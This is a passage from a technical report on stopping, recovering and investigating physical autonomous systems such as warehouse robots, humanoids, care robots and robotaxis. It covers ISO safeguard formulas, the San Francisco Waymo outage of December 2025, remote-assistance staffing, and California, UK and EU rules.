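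To decide where a safeguard has to detect a person, engineers add the person's own movement, as in the first warehouse calculation. The rules for this are in ISO 13855, or ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), whose current edition adds a calculation for machines that move about among people who may approach from any direction. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula as

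S = (K × T) + D_DS + S_M + Z

For a machine that stays in one place, S_M drops out.

| Input | Meaning | What can change it in service |
|---|---|---|
| K | The person's approach speed: 1.6 metres per second for walking, 2.0 for a reaching arm | Nothing about the machine, but people who run exceed it |
| T | The time from detection until the machine has stopped | A heavier load, a slippery floor, worn brakes, a slower control signal |
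| D_DS | How far a body part can get past the safeguard before it responds | A different sensor, or the same sensor remounted |
| S_M | How far the hazard itself moves during T | Speed, load, slope and floor |
| Z | An allowance for effects such as measurement error and fading brake torque | Brake wear and sensor condition |

The loaded robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to brake, so T is 1.8 seconds. In that time a person walks 2.9 metres and the robot travels 1.6 metres, a total of about 4.5 metres before either allowance. The robot's scanner detects people at 4 metres, so the claim that it stops in time is false with this load. If the operator limits loaded robots to 1.2 metres per second, the total falls to 3.5 metres, which leaves half a metre for the allowances.

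Pilz explains that engineers who determine T by measurement must use the highest of ten results. But ten runs with an empty robot on a new floor are poor evidence about a full one on a worn floor, so the operator has to repeat the test at the heaviest load and on the worst floor that the safety case allows. The ISO standard also excludes people who run, jump or fall, and covers only people aged 14 and over. The walking speed in its formula therefore cannot be used to show that a delivery robot in a public place will protect a child who runs out of a doorway.

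### When standstill or loss of power is dangerous

A care robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair can cause harm by stopping halfway. Eide and Holt therefore distinguish between withdrawing a robot's permission to work and physically stopping it. In their protocol, a robot that loses permission first switches to a restricted mode and slows down. It then continues its current action until it reaches a safe intermediate position, such as having the patient back on a supported surface, and asks for a qualified person to take over. If nobody does within a set time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop. Cutting power immediately is a last resort for events such as a collision or excessive force.

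This order is sensible, but Eide and Holt have not tested it or set time limits for the steps. The last resort, cutting the power, also brings back the original problem, because excessive force is quite likely while the robot is holding someone. In that case, cutting the power is acceptable only if the arms lock mechanically and staff can free the patient.

Loss of power can set a stationary machine moving. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil that an engineer parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

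An aircraft in flight can't safely stop in place. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". A stop order for delivery drones needs a similar exception, along with a list of places where they can land.

### The industrial humanoid study

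A humanoid robot needs power and working software to stay upright, so a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, makes it fall. Existing machine standards are based on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

The test cell measured about 3 by 1.5 metres. A Unitree G1 humanoid walked between two workstations along a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. The light curtain and an emergency stop button fed a safety controller, which sent stop commands to the robot by radio. An ordinary onboard computer received the commands and passed them to the program that kept the robot balanced. The robot was to halt by itself if valid messages stopped arriving for longer than a set limit.

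If a person or object broke the light curtain, or someone pressed the button, the safety function required the robot to stop, stand in balance and remain stopped until it was manually reset. The robot also had a laser scanner that could stop it for obstacles, but the engineers left the scanner out of the safety argument because they had not established how reliable or independent it was.

They compiled the following times for each stage from data sheets, settings and measurements.

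| Stage | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 |
| Radio message arrives | 30–39, with a limit of 192 |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 |
| Robot reaches a standstill | 300–1,000 |

The paper gives a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum of the longest times if the radio message takes 39 milliseconds. If the message takes the full 192 milliseconds that the system permits, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. At walking speed, a person covers 1.8 metres in the shorter time and 2 metres in the longer one. Either distance exceeds the cell's shorter side, even without counting the robot's own movement.

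The engineers calculated separation with an older form of the ISO formula, which has no term for a moving hazard. Because the robot might walk towards the light curtain, they restricted its route and speed. An operator who uses the current edition would have to add the robot's travel to the calculation.

They planned eight scenarios, with 20 to 30 trials of each if resources allowed:

- someone breaks the light curtain while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down (three scenarios)
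- someone presses the emergency stop while the robot walks or handles the cube (two scenarios)
- the robot loses communication while moving
- staff reset and restart the robot repeatedly
- the engineers watch for unnecessary stops.

The paper reports trial results only for loss of communication. The engineers switched off the radio access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. They left the reliability of the other stops, the rate of unnecessary stops and the stopping distance at different speeds to a follow-up study.

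The automatic halt worked in all 12 trials, which is encouraging but shows, with 95% confidence, only that it works at least 78% of the time. That is far short of the conventional design's one failure in 15,000 years. The trials also don't cover the most likely reason for a stop, a person walking through the light curtain.

The conventional design reaches its figure because two contactors carry out the reaction. In the humanoid, an ordinary computer and a proprietary balancing program do this, and nobody has established a failure rate for either. Ding and colleagues therefore claim only that engineers can assess the equipment outside the robot by existing methods. They reasonably stop short of claiming that the whole system meets the highest safety level.

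Better electronics would not solve the whole problem, because the robot's ability to stop depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it usually can't freeze and must first place that foot where it can regain its balance. Past a certain level, braking harder increases the danger because it may leave the robot unable to recover. ISO's distances don't address the fall itself, because the standard excludes risks from "gravity falls".

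The stop category is also unclear. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the halt to category 1, but say a firm classification depends on whether and when the robot's power is removed. While the robot stands under power, its state is closer to category 2, which ISO 13850 doesn't permit for an emergency stop. Lowering the robot onto a support or into a crouch before cutting the power might solve this, but Ding and colleagues did not test it.

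In the meantime, the engineers suggest limiting the robot's walking speed and using physical measures against falls. For an operator, this means keeping people out of the area the robot could hit if it fell in any direction. The G1 is a small humanoid, and a taller, heavier one would need more room.

### Where a vehicle should stop

A stopped car can be dangerous because of where it stops. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe a robotaxi that halted on San Francisco's streetcar tracks in September 2022 and held up a streetcar with 140 passengers for seven minutes, until an employee arrived and moved the robotaxi. Nobody was hurt, but stopping in front of an ambulance could have had worse consequences. Thieme and colleagues suggest that robotaxis that blocked a street that June might have caused less disruption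 if they had driven to a parking space first.

In the hierarchy of minimal risk conditions mentioned earlier, the better stopping places demand more from a vehicle that already has a fault.

| Where the vehicle stops | What must still work | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, without steering | Brakes | The vehicle leaves its lane on a bend, or traffic hits it from behind |
| In its lane | Brakes, steering and lane detection | Traffic hits it from behind, or it blocks emergency vehicles |
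| On the hard shoulder or at the roadside | All of these, plus detection of nearby traffic and free space | Passing traffic hits the vehicle or people who get out |
| Off the road, for example in a car park | Nearly the whole driving system, perhaps for several minutes | The fault gets worse on the way |

The danger of stopping in lane depends partly on how far other drivers can see. A driver who approaches at 29 metres per second, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 114 metres to stop. Drivers can usually see that far on a straight road in daylight, but they may not in fog or when the stopped car is just past the crest of a hill. Moving to the shoulder avoids much of this danger, but if the move takes 15 seconds at an average of 20 metres per second, the car has to drive another 300 metres with its fault.

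United Nations rules have given developers increasing freedom to choose where an automated car stops. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping with a human driver available to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to do so, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at motorway speed stops in the 120 metres calculated earlier. In 2022 the UN amended the regulation to allow automated lane changes, so the car can reach a better stopping place.

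The global rules of June 2026 cover vehicles with no driver ready to take over. They rely mainly on the safety case, so the manufacturer has to justify its choice of stopping place. A stop in lane and a stop in a car park can both satisfy the European Union's definition of a minimal risk condition, so the definition doesn't settle that choice. A good safety case would match each kind of stop to particular faults and roads, and give evidence that the vehicle selects the best one it can still carry out.

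### Who may stop a machine, and on what evidence

Stopping technology is useless if nobody decides to use it. Perez, a law professor, examines who has the authority to stop a system, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. His simplest case is an escalator, because anyone may press the stop button and the danger is usually visible.

Steven McCluskey died ten days after an accident on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, in 2026. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February, he fell at the bottom of the escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A few tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

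The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The accidents show that an operator can't assume bystanders will act just because a button is within reach, but two cases are too few to show that the campaign made the difference.

Letting everyone stop a machine makes sense when a stop is nearly always safe. When stopping can be dangerous, the law often gives the decision to someone other than the person who raises the alarm. At California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order it. On current British trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes. The driver can then continue to the next platform, where people can leave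 safely.

A 2013 incident at Holland Park station in London showed the weakness of this arrangement. Smoke filled a carriage, and passengers pulled the alarm but perceived little or no response. About 13 of them climbed out onto the track. A driverless shuttle with a "stop" button that only contacts a remote centre could have the same problem. The shuttle should tell passengers at once that somebody has received the alarm and what will happen next.

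Police and firefighters may have the authority to stop a driverless vehicle but no means of controlling it from outside. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. An operator therefore has to decide which of their gestures the vehicle will respond to, or which controls they can use, and test these in the same way as the buttons inside.

The question of how much evidence justifies a stop is more pressing when the stop covers a whole fleet. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX within days of the type's second fatal crash, before investigators had found the cause, and China had grounded it two days earlier. By contrast, a court blocked the six-month halt to deepwater drilling that the US government ordered after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The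 government then issued a second order to the same effect.

All the aircraft shared the same flight-control design, so a crash of one was evidence about the others, while drilling rigs differ more. A fleet of robots running the same software is more like the aircraft, so an operator could reasonably suspend the whole fleet after one serious unexplained failure and release only the machines it can show are different.

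### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents using fixed instructions. After Perez excluded those in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, about 80%, no person or mechanism stopped the system. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, infrastructure providers, regulators and courts made the rest.

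In 632 of the incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop would have been possible but that something was missing, usually legal or institutional authority. For physical harm, however, the missing element was technical in 51 of 64 cases. Among systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, it was technical in 30 of 35 cases, and 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots.

This supports the view that physical systems mostly lacked the means to stop, but the numbers are small and the category of physical harm is misleading because it includes chatbots and similar systems. These accounted for 18 of the 51 technical gaps, for example in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, while only 24 involved vehicles or robots. The technical share is still about 72% if those 18 are excluded and all 13 legal gaps are kept.

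"Means" also has a broad sense here. One of Perez's examples is a Tesla that drove under a white lorry trailer in 2016. The car had working brakes, but its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky. Another example is a security robot that hit a small child in a shopping mall. The study is therefore at least as much about failures of detection as about missing buttons or weak brakes, and more emergency stops would not have prevented these accidents.

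The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevents harm is less likely to reach it, and the 80% figure isn't the failure rate of stopping in general. The classification rules are also hard to apply. Perez excludes the mall's decision to dock its robots within days of the collision, because he doesn't treat a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. But he includes Uber's suspension of testing after the fatal Tempe crash.

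Using language models to classify the incidents adds further uncertainty. The models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Allowing for chance, Perez calculates agreement scores of 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect, although such scores tend to look low when most cases fall into one category. He resolved disagreements about physical harm himself. He also re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five. He gives no agreement score for the division into legal and technical gaps, on which the finding about physical systems depends.

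### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop or be able to stop. Three of the seven apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and one of South Korea's two framework acts. None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

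The survey leaves out vehicle codes and other laws for activities that existed before AI, so it greatly understates government powers over physical machines. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Texas requires its transport authority to restrict or withdraw an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not in a safe condition. An operator needs to check these laws as well as AI laws.

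The AI Act requires that a person can interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure, and that the system halts "in a safe state". The organisation using the system must also suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Eide and Holt note that the EU has postponed some obligations for high-risk systems. The Act doesn't define a safe state or give any public authority the power to press the button. For a care robot, the manufacturer and the hospital would have to agree on the positions in which it may stop. The hospital would also have to decide who on the ward may stop it and train the night staff to do so.

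## Who recovers a stopped system and who repairs it

After a machine stops, someone has to make the scene safe, for example by warning traffic and making sure the machine won't move again. Someone also has to move the machine out of the way and help any passengers out, and someone has to correct the fault. An operator needs a named person for each task, because the person who can do one often can't do the others.

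Suppose a driverless car's steering fails on a busy street. A remote assistant can immobilise the car and speak to the passengers within a minute, but can't steer it to the kerb. A tow crew can move the car, but has to get there first. A mechanic can replace the steering motor overnight. If the motor's design is at fault, however, only the manufacturer can correct it, and must do so in every car of that model.

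| Task | Who can act | Access they need | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the scene safe | Remote assistant, site staff, police or firefighters | Live camera views, a command that immobilises the machine, and a way to confirm on the spot that autonomy is off | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Move the machine and free people | Remote assistant if the machine still works; otherwise a field crew, tow truck or firefighters | Manual controls or an override, door releases, towing instructions | Minutes from a distance, half an hour or more by road |
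| Correct the fault | Operator's mechanics for a broken part; manufacturer or software supplier for a design fault | Fault data, spare parts and calibration tools; for software, the authority to release an update | Hours for a part, days to months for a design |

The times are estimates. Access can matter more than distance. A worker can walk to a stopped warehouse robot in a minute, but if it has spring-loaded brakes, nobody can push it without a separate brake release. A drone that lands in a locked garden may be out of reach until the owner comes home, even if it is undamaged.

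### What a remote assistant can do

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of new rules, distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, or tells it to go to a minimal risk condition, while the vehicle keeps driving itself.

This is why one assistant can serve many vehicles, and why a short delay on the radio link does little harm. It also means an assistant can help only a vehicle that still has a network connection and a working driving system, so someone has to go to a vehicle with a flat battery or a broken axle.

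Before companies had much experience with stopped systems, they usually sent staff to recover them. Thieme and colleagues report that more than half a dozen robotaxis blocked a San Francisco street for a couple of hours in June 2022, until employees moved them by hand.

### Staffing for failures that happen together

Suppose an operator has 500 vehicles in a city and 25 assistants on duty, and each request takes an assistant 3 minutes. On a normal day, each vehicle requests help about once every five hours. That makes 100 requests an hour, or 300 minutes of work for a team with 1,500 minutes available. The assistants are free four-fifths of the time, and vehicles hardly ever wait.

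Then all 500 vehicles stop at once. With N vehicles, a handling time s and c assistants, clearing the queue takes

T = N × s / c

which is 500 × 3 / 25, or 60 minutes. The average vehicle waits nearly half an hour before anyone looks at it. The normal-day figures gave no warning of this because they assumed that vehicles need help independently of one another. It is the same mistake as assuming that two sensors fail independently when glare affects both.

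Even an hour is optimistic, because it assumes each vehicle asks for help only once. If dark traffic lights are the cause, a vehicle may reach another one ten minutes after getting help and need help again. In that case, the team's capacity of 500 requests an hour is enough to help each vehicle once an hour, so each vehicle spends 10 minutes driving, 3 minutes getting help and 47 minutes waiting. About 390 vehicles are stopped in the queue at any moment until the power returns.

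Hiring more assistants would be expensive. The operator would need 150 assistants to clear the original queue in 10 minutes, and most of them would have nothing to do on other days. If the software let nine out of ten vehicles continue without asking, the existing 25 assistants could handle the remaining 50 vehicles in 6 minutes. But the vehicles would then be making decisions that their designers wanted a person to check.

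The operator can also change the order of the queue. A vehicle stopped in front of a fire station waits at most 3 minutes if assistants can move its request to the front, but as long as any other vehicle if they take requests in order of arrival. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that stalled robotaxis can block one another, so assistants may have to free particular vehicles first. The blocking is hard to see in software that presents each vehicle as a separate request.

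### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, and robotaxis stopped in the middle of rides, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks also failed.

The cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes also ask a person to confirm its choice, a precaution from the company's early days. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that left cars waiting in the road for answers.

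*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed for the city's transport and emergency departments, gives the best public figures, which Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the outage area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. That is about two per car on average, which fits the pattern of repeated requests. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stoppages.

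If each stoppage had needed 3 minutes of help, the day's total would have been about 80 hours of work, or seven assistants working for eleven hours. KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. So a shortage of staff for that total workload doesn't explain the backlog. Either many of the requests came at once, or they took much longer than 3 minutes, or the failing networks slowed everything down. The count also leaves out every request that assistants answered within two minutes. Waymo could settle this with its own records, but it told the regulator that the details were confidential. It also declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has for each vehicle in service, according to a summary of their March 2026 hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

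In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on. In the rest, up to 64, someone had to fetch the car, and Waymo's spokesperson told KQED that its roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times. Even this small share is a serious load for a field team. If ten crews had each taken 45 minutes per car, including the drive through gridlock, the last car would have waited more than four and a half hours.

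### Effects on the emergency services

San Francisco's fire department identified three incidents in its dispatch records. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic to let other crews in. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company at 5:28 and were still asking at 5:55 when its field team would arrive, and the ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. At a fire in Chinatown, another Waymo blocked the street in front of a fire crew while a dispatcher waited on hold.

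Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

A surge need not have this effect. The 31 calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, including hold time, over five hours. That is about half of one person's working time, so two or three people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly all of them promptly, even if some calls came together. They would also have needed the authority to give priority to a car that was blocking an ambulance.

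Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension ended new trips but did not move cars that were already stuck, and the cars that could still move had to find somewhere to park. Stalled Waymos blocked public transport vehicles in at least seven cases, in one case for 41 minutes.

SFMTA concedes that nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the outage. Most of the 3,978 emergency calls that day were unrelated to the robotaxis. City staff also had more urgent work than recording blocked streets, so the reports probably undercount the blockages. The city wants stricter rules and Waymo has a business to protect, and they disagree on how often first responders had to move a car (at least four times according to the city, twice according to Waymo). The dispatch times are the strongest evidence, and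 they are enough to show that recovery failed in those cases.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo sent its fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The company also revised its procedures for outages, gave its hotline staff more training and set up a way to triage urgent problems. It said it had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers at the March hearing.

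The update addresses the cause of the queue, which is better than adding people to handle it. It also changes a claim in the safety case, because people now check fewer crossings. Waymo's evidence is that its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals without incident. If the crossings were independent, that would support, with 95% confidence, an incident rate below about 1 in 2,300 crossings. But assistants confirmed some of those crossings, perhaps the hardest ones, so the record is weaker evidence for cars that decide alone.

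On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos became stranded again, this time in heavy traffic after the fireworks in the city's Presidio district. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The traffic lights weren't the cause, so the incident doesn't show that the update failed, but it does show that fixing one cause won't necessarily prevent a mass stoppage with another. A remote assistant can't help a car with a flat battery, so after a long wait, a car that a 3-minute conversation could have got moving may need a tow. Two weeks later the mayor asked the state for new standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

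### When the assistants lose their tools too

The cars in San Francisco stopped mostly because they needed guidance. A mass stoppage can also begin in systems that a whole fleet shares, such as its central servers or mobile network, or with a faulty update. Operators should plan for that case separately. The stoppage of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis reported in Wuhan, China, in 2026 gives operators of any large fleet a reason to do so.

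If the shared system is down, the assistants can't see the vehicles or send them anything, so adding assistants doesn't help. Each vehicle then needs a person beside it or a fallback that works without a connection. With 100 stranded cars, ten crews and 30 minutes per car, recovery takes five hours. Passengers need a way to open the doors and to learn whether it is safe to get out, and neither should depend on the failed link. A good fallback is for a car that loses contact to continue to a legal parking place, as long as its sensors and controls still work, so that it can wait for a crew without blocking anyone.

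### California's rules of April 2026

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Several of the duties come from a 2024 state law and took effect on 1 July. For vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), the manufacturer has to certify that:

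- staff who know the vehicle's situation answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds
- an official standing near the vehicle can also reach such staff within 30 seconds through a voice link
- these staff can immobilise the vehicle, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it
- the company tells its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency geofencing message, an electronic order from an emergency official.

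The 30-second limit on answering calls would have made a great difference to the dispatchers of December 2025. But the rules set no deadline for moving the vehicle, so a company could answer every call in 20 seconds and still leave an ambulance blocked until a tow truck arrives.

The geofencing duty has a similar limit. The DMV's announcement says that vehicles inside the area must leave and that no others may enter, but the adopted rule requires only that the manufacturer "issue direction" to its fleet in time. An earlier draft would have prohibited vehicles from operating in the area until officials lifted the order. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed this after commenters said the draft went further than the law. At the Chinatown fire, the city sent "avoid the area" messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., and at 5:43 a Waymo was fully blocking a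 nearby street. A two-minute rule might have kept that car away if it had not yet arrived, but a car that is already stuck may be unable to obey an order to leave.

The rules require remote assistants to have a driving licence, training for each type of request they handle, and the ability to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop. The California DMV sets no ratio of assistants to vehicles and instead requires the manufacturer to describe how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time. This is reasonable, because the right number depends on how often vehicles request help and how long each answer takes. But the calculation should be checked closely, because a company that bases it on an average day will arrive at the 25 assistants in the earlier example.

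The manufacturer also has to publish a plan for first responders that explains how to approach the vehicle, disconnect the power, confirm that autonomy is off, find and free passengers, cut the bodywork safely and in the right places, and tow the vehicle away. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders, which helps, but San Francisco officials object to relying on them because firefighters can't fight a fire while they are moving a car. At the hearing, Waymo accepted that emergency crews were doing too much of this work.

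Another state body, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates passenger service. In May 2026 its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff found the answer responsive and approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state in August. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the December outage. Staff replied that the DMV is responsible for road safety and that the protest raised policy questions outside their review. The approval therefore shows that Waymo submitted its procedures, but not that they would clear a stalled car from trolley tracks.

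### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the two roles to two kinds of company. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. When no one in the vehicle is responsible for driving, a licensed operator, the company that runs the fleet, has its own duty to detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The Act leaves most of the detail, including any response times, to later regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

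The EU's AI Act deals more with correction than with recovery. If a provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. If a deployer, the organisation that uses the system, suspends it because of a risk, it must also alert the provider. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

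The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own product laws, so it doesn't set most of these duties for operators of robotaxis or drones. Where it does apply, it doesn't assign responsibility for recovering a stopped system. If a care robot stops while holding a patient, for example, the hospital has to decide who lifts the patient down.

### When three companies share one vehicle

Waymo writes its own driving software and runs its own service, so the city at least knew which company to call. In other fleets, several companies divide this work. Suppose one company supplies the software, a second builds delivery vans, and a third owns and runs 200 of them. One evening, one of the vans stops at a junction with a brake warning.

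The software company's assistant answers the police in 20 seconds but can't move the van, because the van maker's brake controller won't release the brakes. The fleet operator's towing contract covers only office hours, so the van blocks the junction all night even though each company has done its own job. Next morning the operator's mechanic locks the van out and replaces a sensor, then finds that only the van maker has the tool to calibrate it. The software company also has to check that the van still brakes as hard as its software was designed for.

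In the California DMV's January draft, the software company and the van maker could both count as manufacturers. The fleet operator would be an "end user", an owner or lessee other than the manufacturer. The manufacturer must answer calls and clear emergency areas, but the end user may own the tow trucks and depots. The DMV does require the manufacturer to describe the roles and responsibilities of personnel when a vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition. A reviewer should check that this description also covers the operator's people and that a contract binds them to it.

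Responsibility for software repairs is clearer. The manufacturer has to certify that it will make the updates needed to improve safety. It must also keep vehicles that other people own off public roads until the updates it has released are installed. An operator could therefore have its whole fleet taken out of service at a time it did not choose, so its contract should specify how much warning it gets. Separate proof is needed that the update works.

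| Question for the contract | Typical gap |
|---|---|
| Who can release the brakes of a vehicle without power? | The maker knows how, but the tow crew has no tool or training |
| Who pays for crews on standby at night? | The manufacturer promised a response, but the operator employs the crews |
| Who may read the fault data? | The mechanic sees a warning light, while the supplier holds the log |
| Who decides that a fault affects the whole fleet? | Each company waits for another to call it a design fault |

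### Evidence that recovery works

Response times are better evidence for a recovery claim than an organisation chart, provided that the operator reports their full spread. The 31 calls in San Francisco lasted five minutes on average, but one lasted 53 minutes. Annual figures can hide a whole evening of late answers. If a hotline takes 10,000 calls a year and answers all of them on time except 31 on one evening, it still meets its target 99.7% of the time. A safety case should therefore give the slowest response times as well as the typical ones, and show the worst hour of the year separately. It should also give the time for the whole recovery, from when the vehicle stops to when the road is clear.

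Staffing evidence should start from a stated surge, such as half the fleet stopping within five minutes. The operator can replay the requests from a real incident against its current staff roster and software to see how long the queue becomes. Waymo could do this with its records from 20 December. San Francisco has asked the state to publish the number, duration and location of such stoppages, because the city has never seen these figures and needs them for planning. Call-in staff count only from the time they can start work, so assistants who need 40 minutes to log in would miss most of an hour-long queue.

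Drills test what the calculation assumes. A tabletop exercise, in which the people involved talk through an emergency, can reveal that nobody knows who authorises a tow, but only an exercise on the road shows whether a firefighter wearing gloves can work the override. If 25 assistants each take 3 minutes per request, they can clear a drill with 50 vehicles in 6 minutes, but 500 vehicles would take them an hour, a delay that the smaller drill would not reveal. Since no city will let an operator stop 500 real cars, the operator can send simulated requests to real assistants while a few real vehicles block a closed street. At least one drill should take place with the mobile network switched off.

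SFMTA wants the state to require much of this. It proposes that companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies on them, test them in joint exercises, and revise them when the fleet or its territory grows. It wants these requirements because, in the city's experience, companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending.

Agreements with the emergency services should be specific enough to test. They should specify a telephone number, another means of contact for when the line is busy, who may move a vehicle and how, and how geofencing messages reach the fleet. At the March hearing, Waymo would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages to its software. Under the new rules, a manufacturer has 30 business days after an official's notice to supply what the official needs to start sending geofencing messages. The parties can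 then test the connection by sending a message for an empty street and measuring how many vehicles turn away and how soon.

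## What logs and field data can and cannot prove

After a crew has moved a stopped machine, someone has to work out why it stopped. By then the machine may be running normally, and often nobody saw what happened, so the investigator depends on recorded data. An operator can also combine data from across its fleet to check whether the claims in its safety case still hold.

### What an investigator needs

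Suppose the warehouse robot brakes hard in an empty aisle. The cause could be a reflective shelf, a failing scanner or a person who has since walked away. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends logging the software and hardware versions, the task, the relevant sensor observations, the actions the software proposed and those the machine carried out, any human intervention, and synchronised times, so that investigators can settle the cause of such an event.

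Logs need separate entries for proposed and executed actions. If the main software proposed to drive on and the monitor braked, the investigator should examine the monitor, but if the main software ordered the stop, the monitor may have played no part. For interventions, Yang and colleagues want a record of who or what had control, when control changed, what information prompted the change, and whether the recipient took over.

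Engineers can also replay the event if they have the sensor data and the exact software version. They feed the recorded data to the software, check that it makes the same decision, and then change one input at a time to find the cause.

### What the law requires vehicles to record

An event data recorder (EDR) is a small memory, usually in a car's airbag controller, that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. UN Regulation No. 160 and US federal rules specify its contents. UN Regulation No. 157, the rule on automated lane keeping, requires a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving, mainly to show whether the driver or the system was in control.

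| What the investigator needs | Event data recorder | Automated-driving recorder (Regulation No. 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Not a standard entry | Software version for each event |
| Sensor inputs | Crash forces, but no camera, radar or laser data | None |
| Actions | Speed and braking, typically for the last 5 seconds | The start of an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre, but not the path |
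| Interventions | The driver's use of the pedals | Switching on and off, requests to take over, and how the driver took over |
| Times | Relative to the crash | Date and time, to within about a second |

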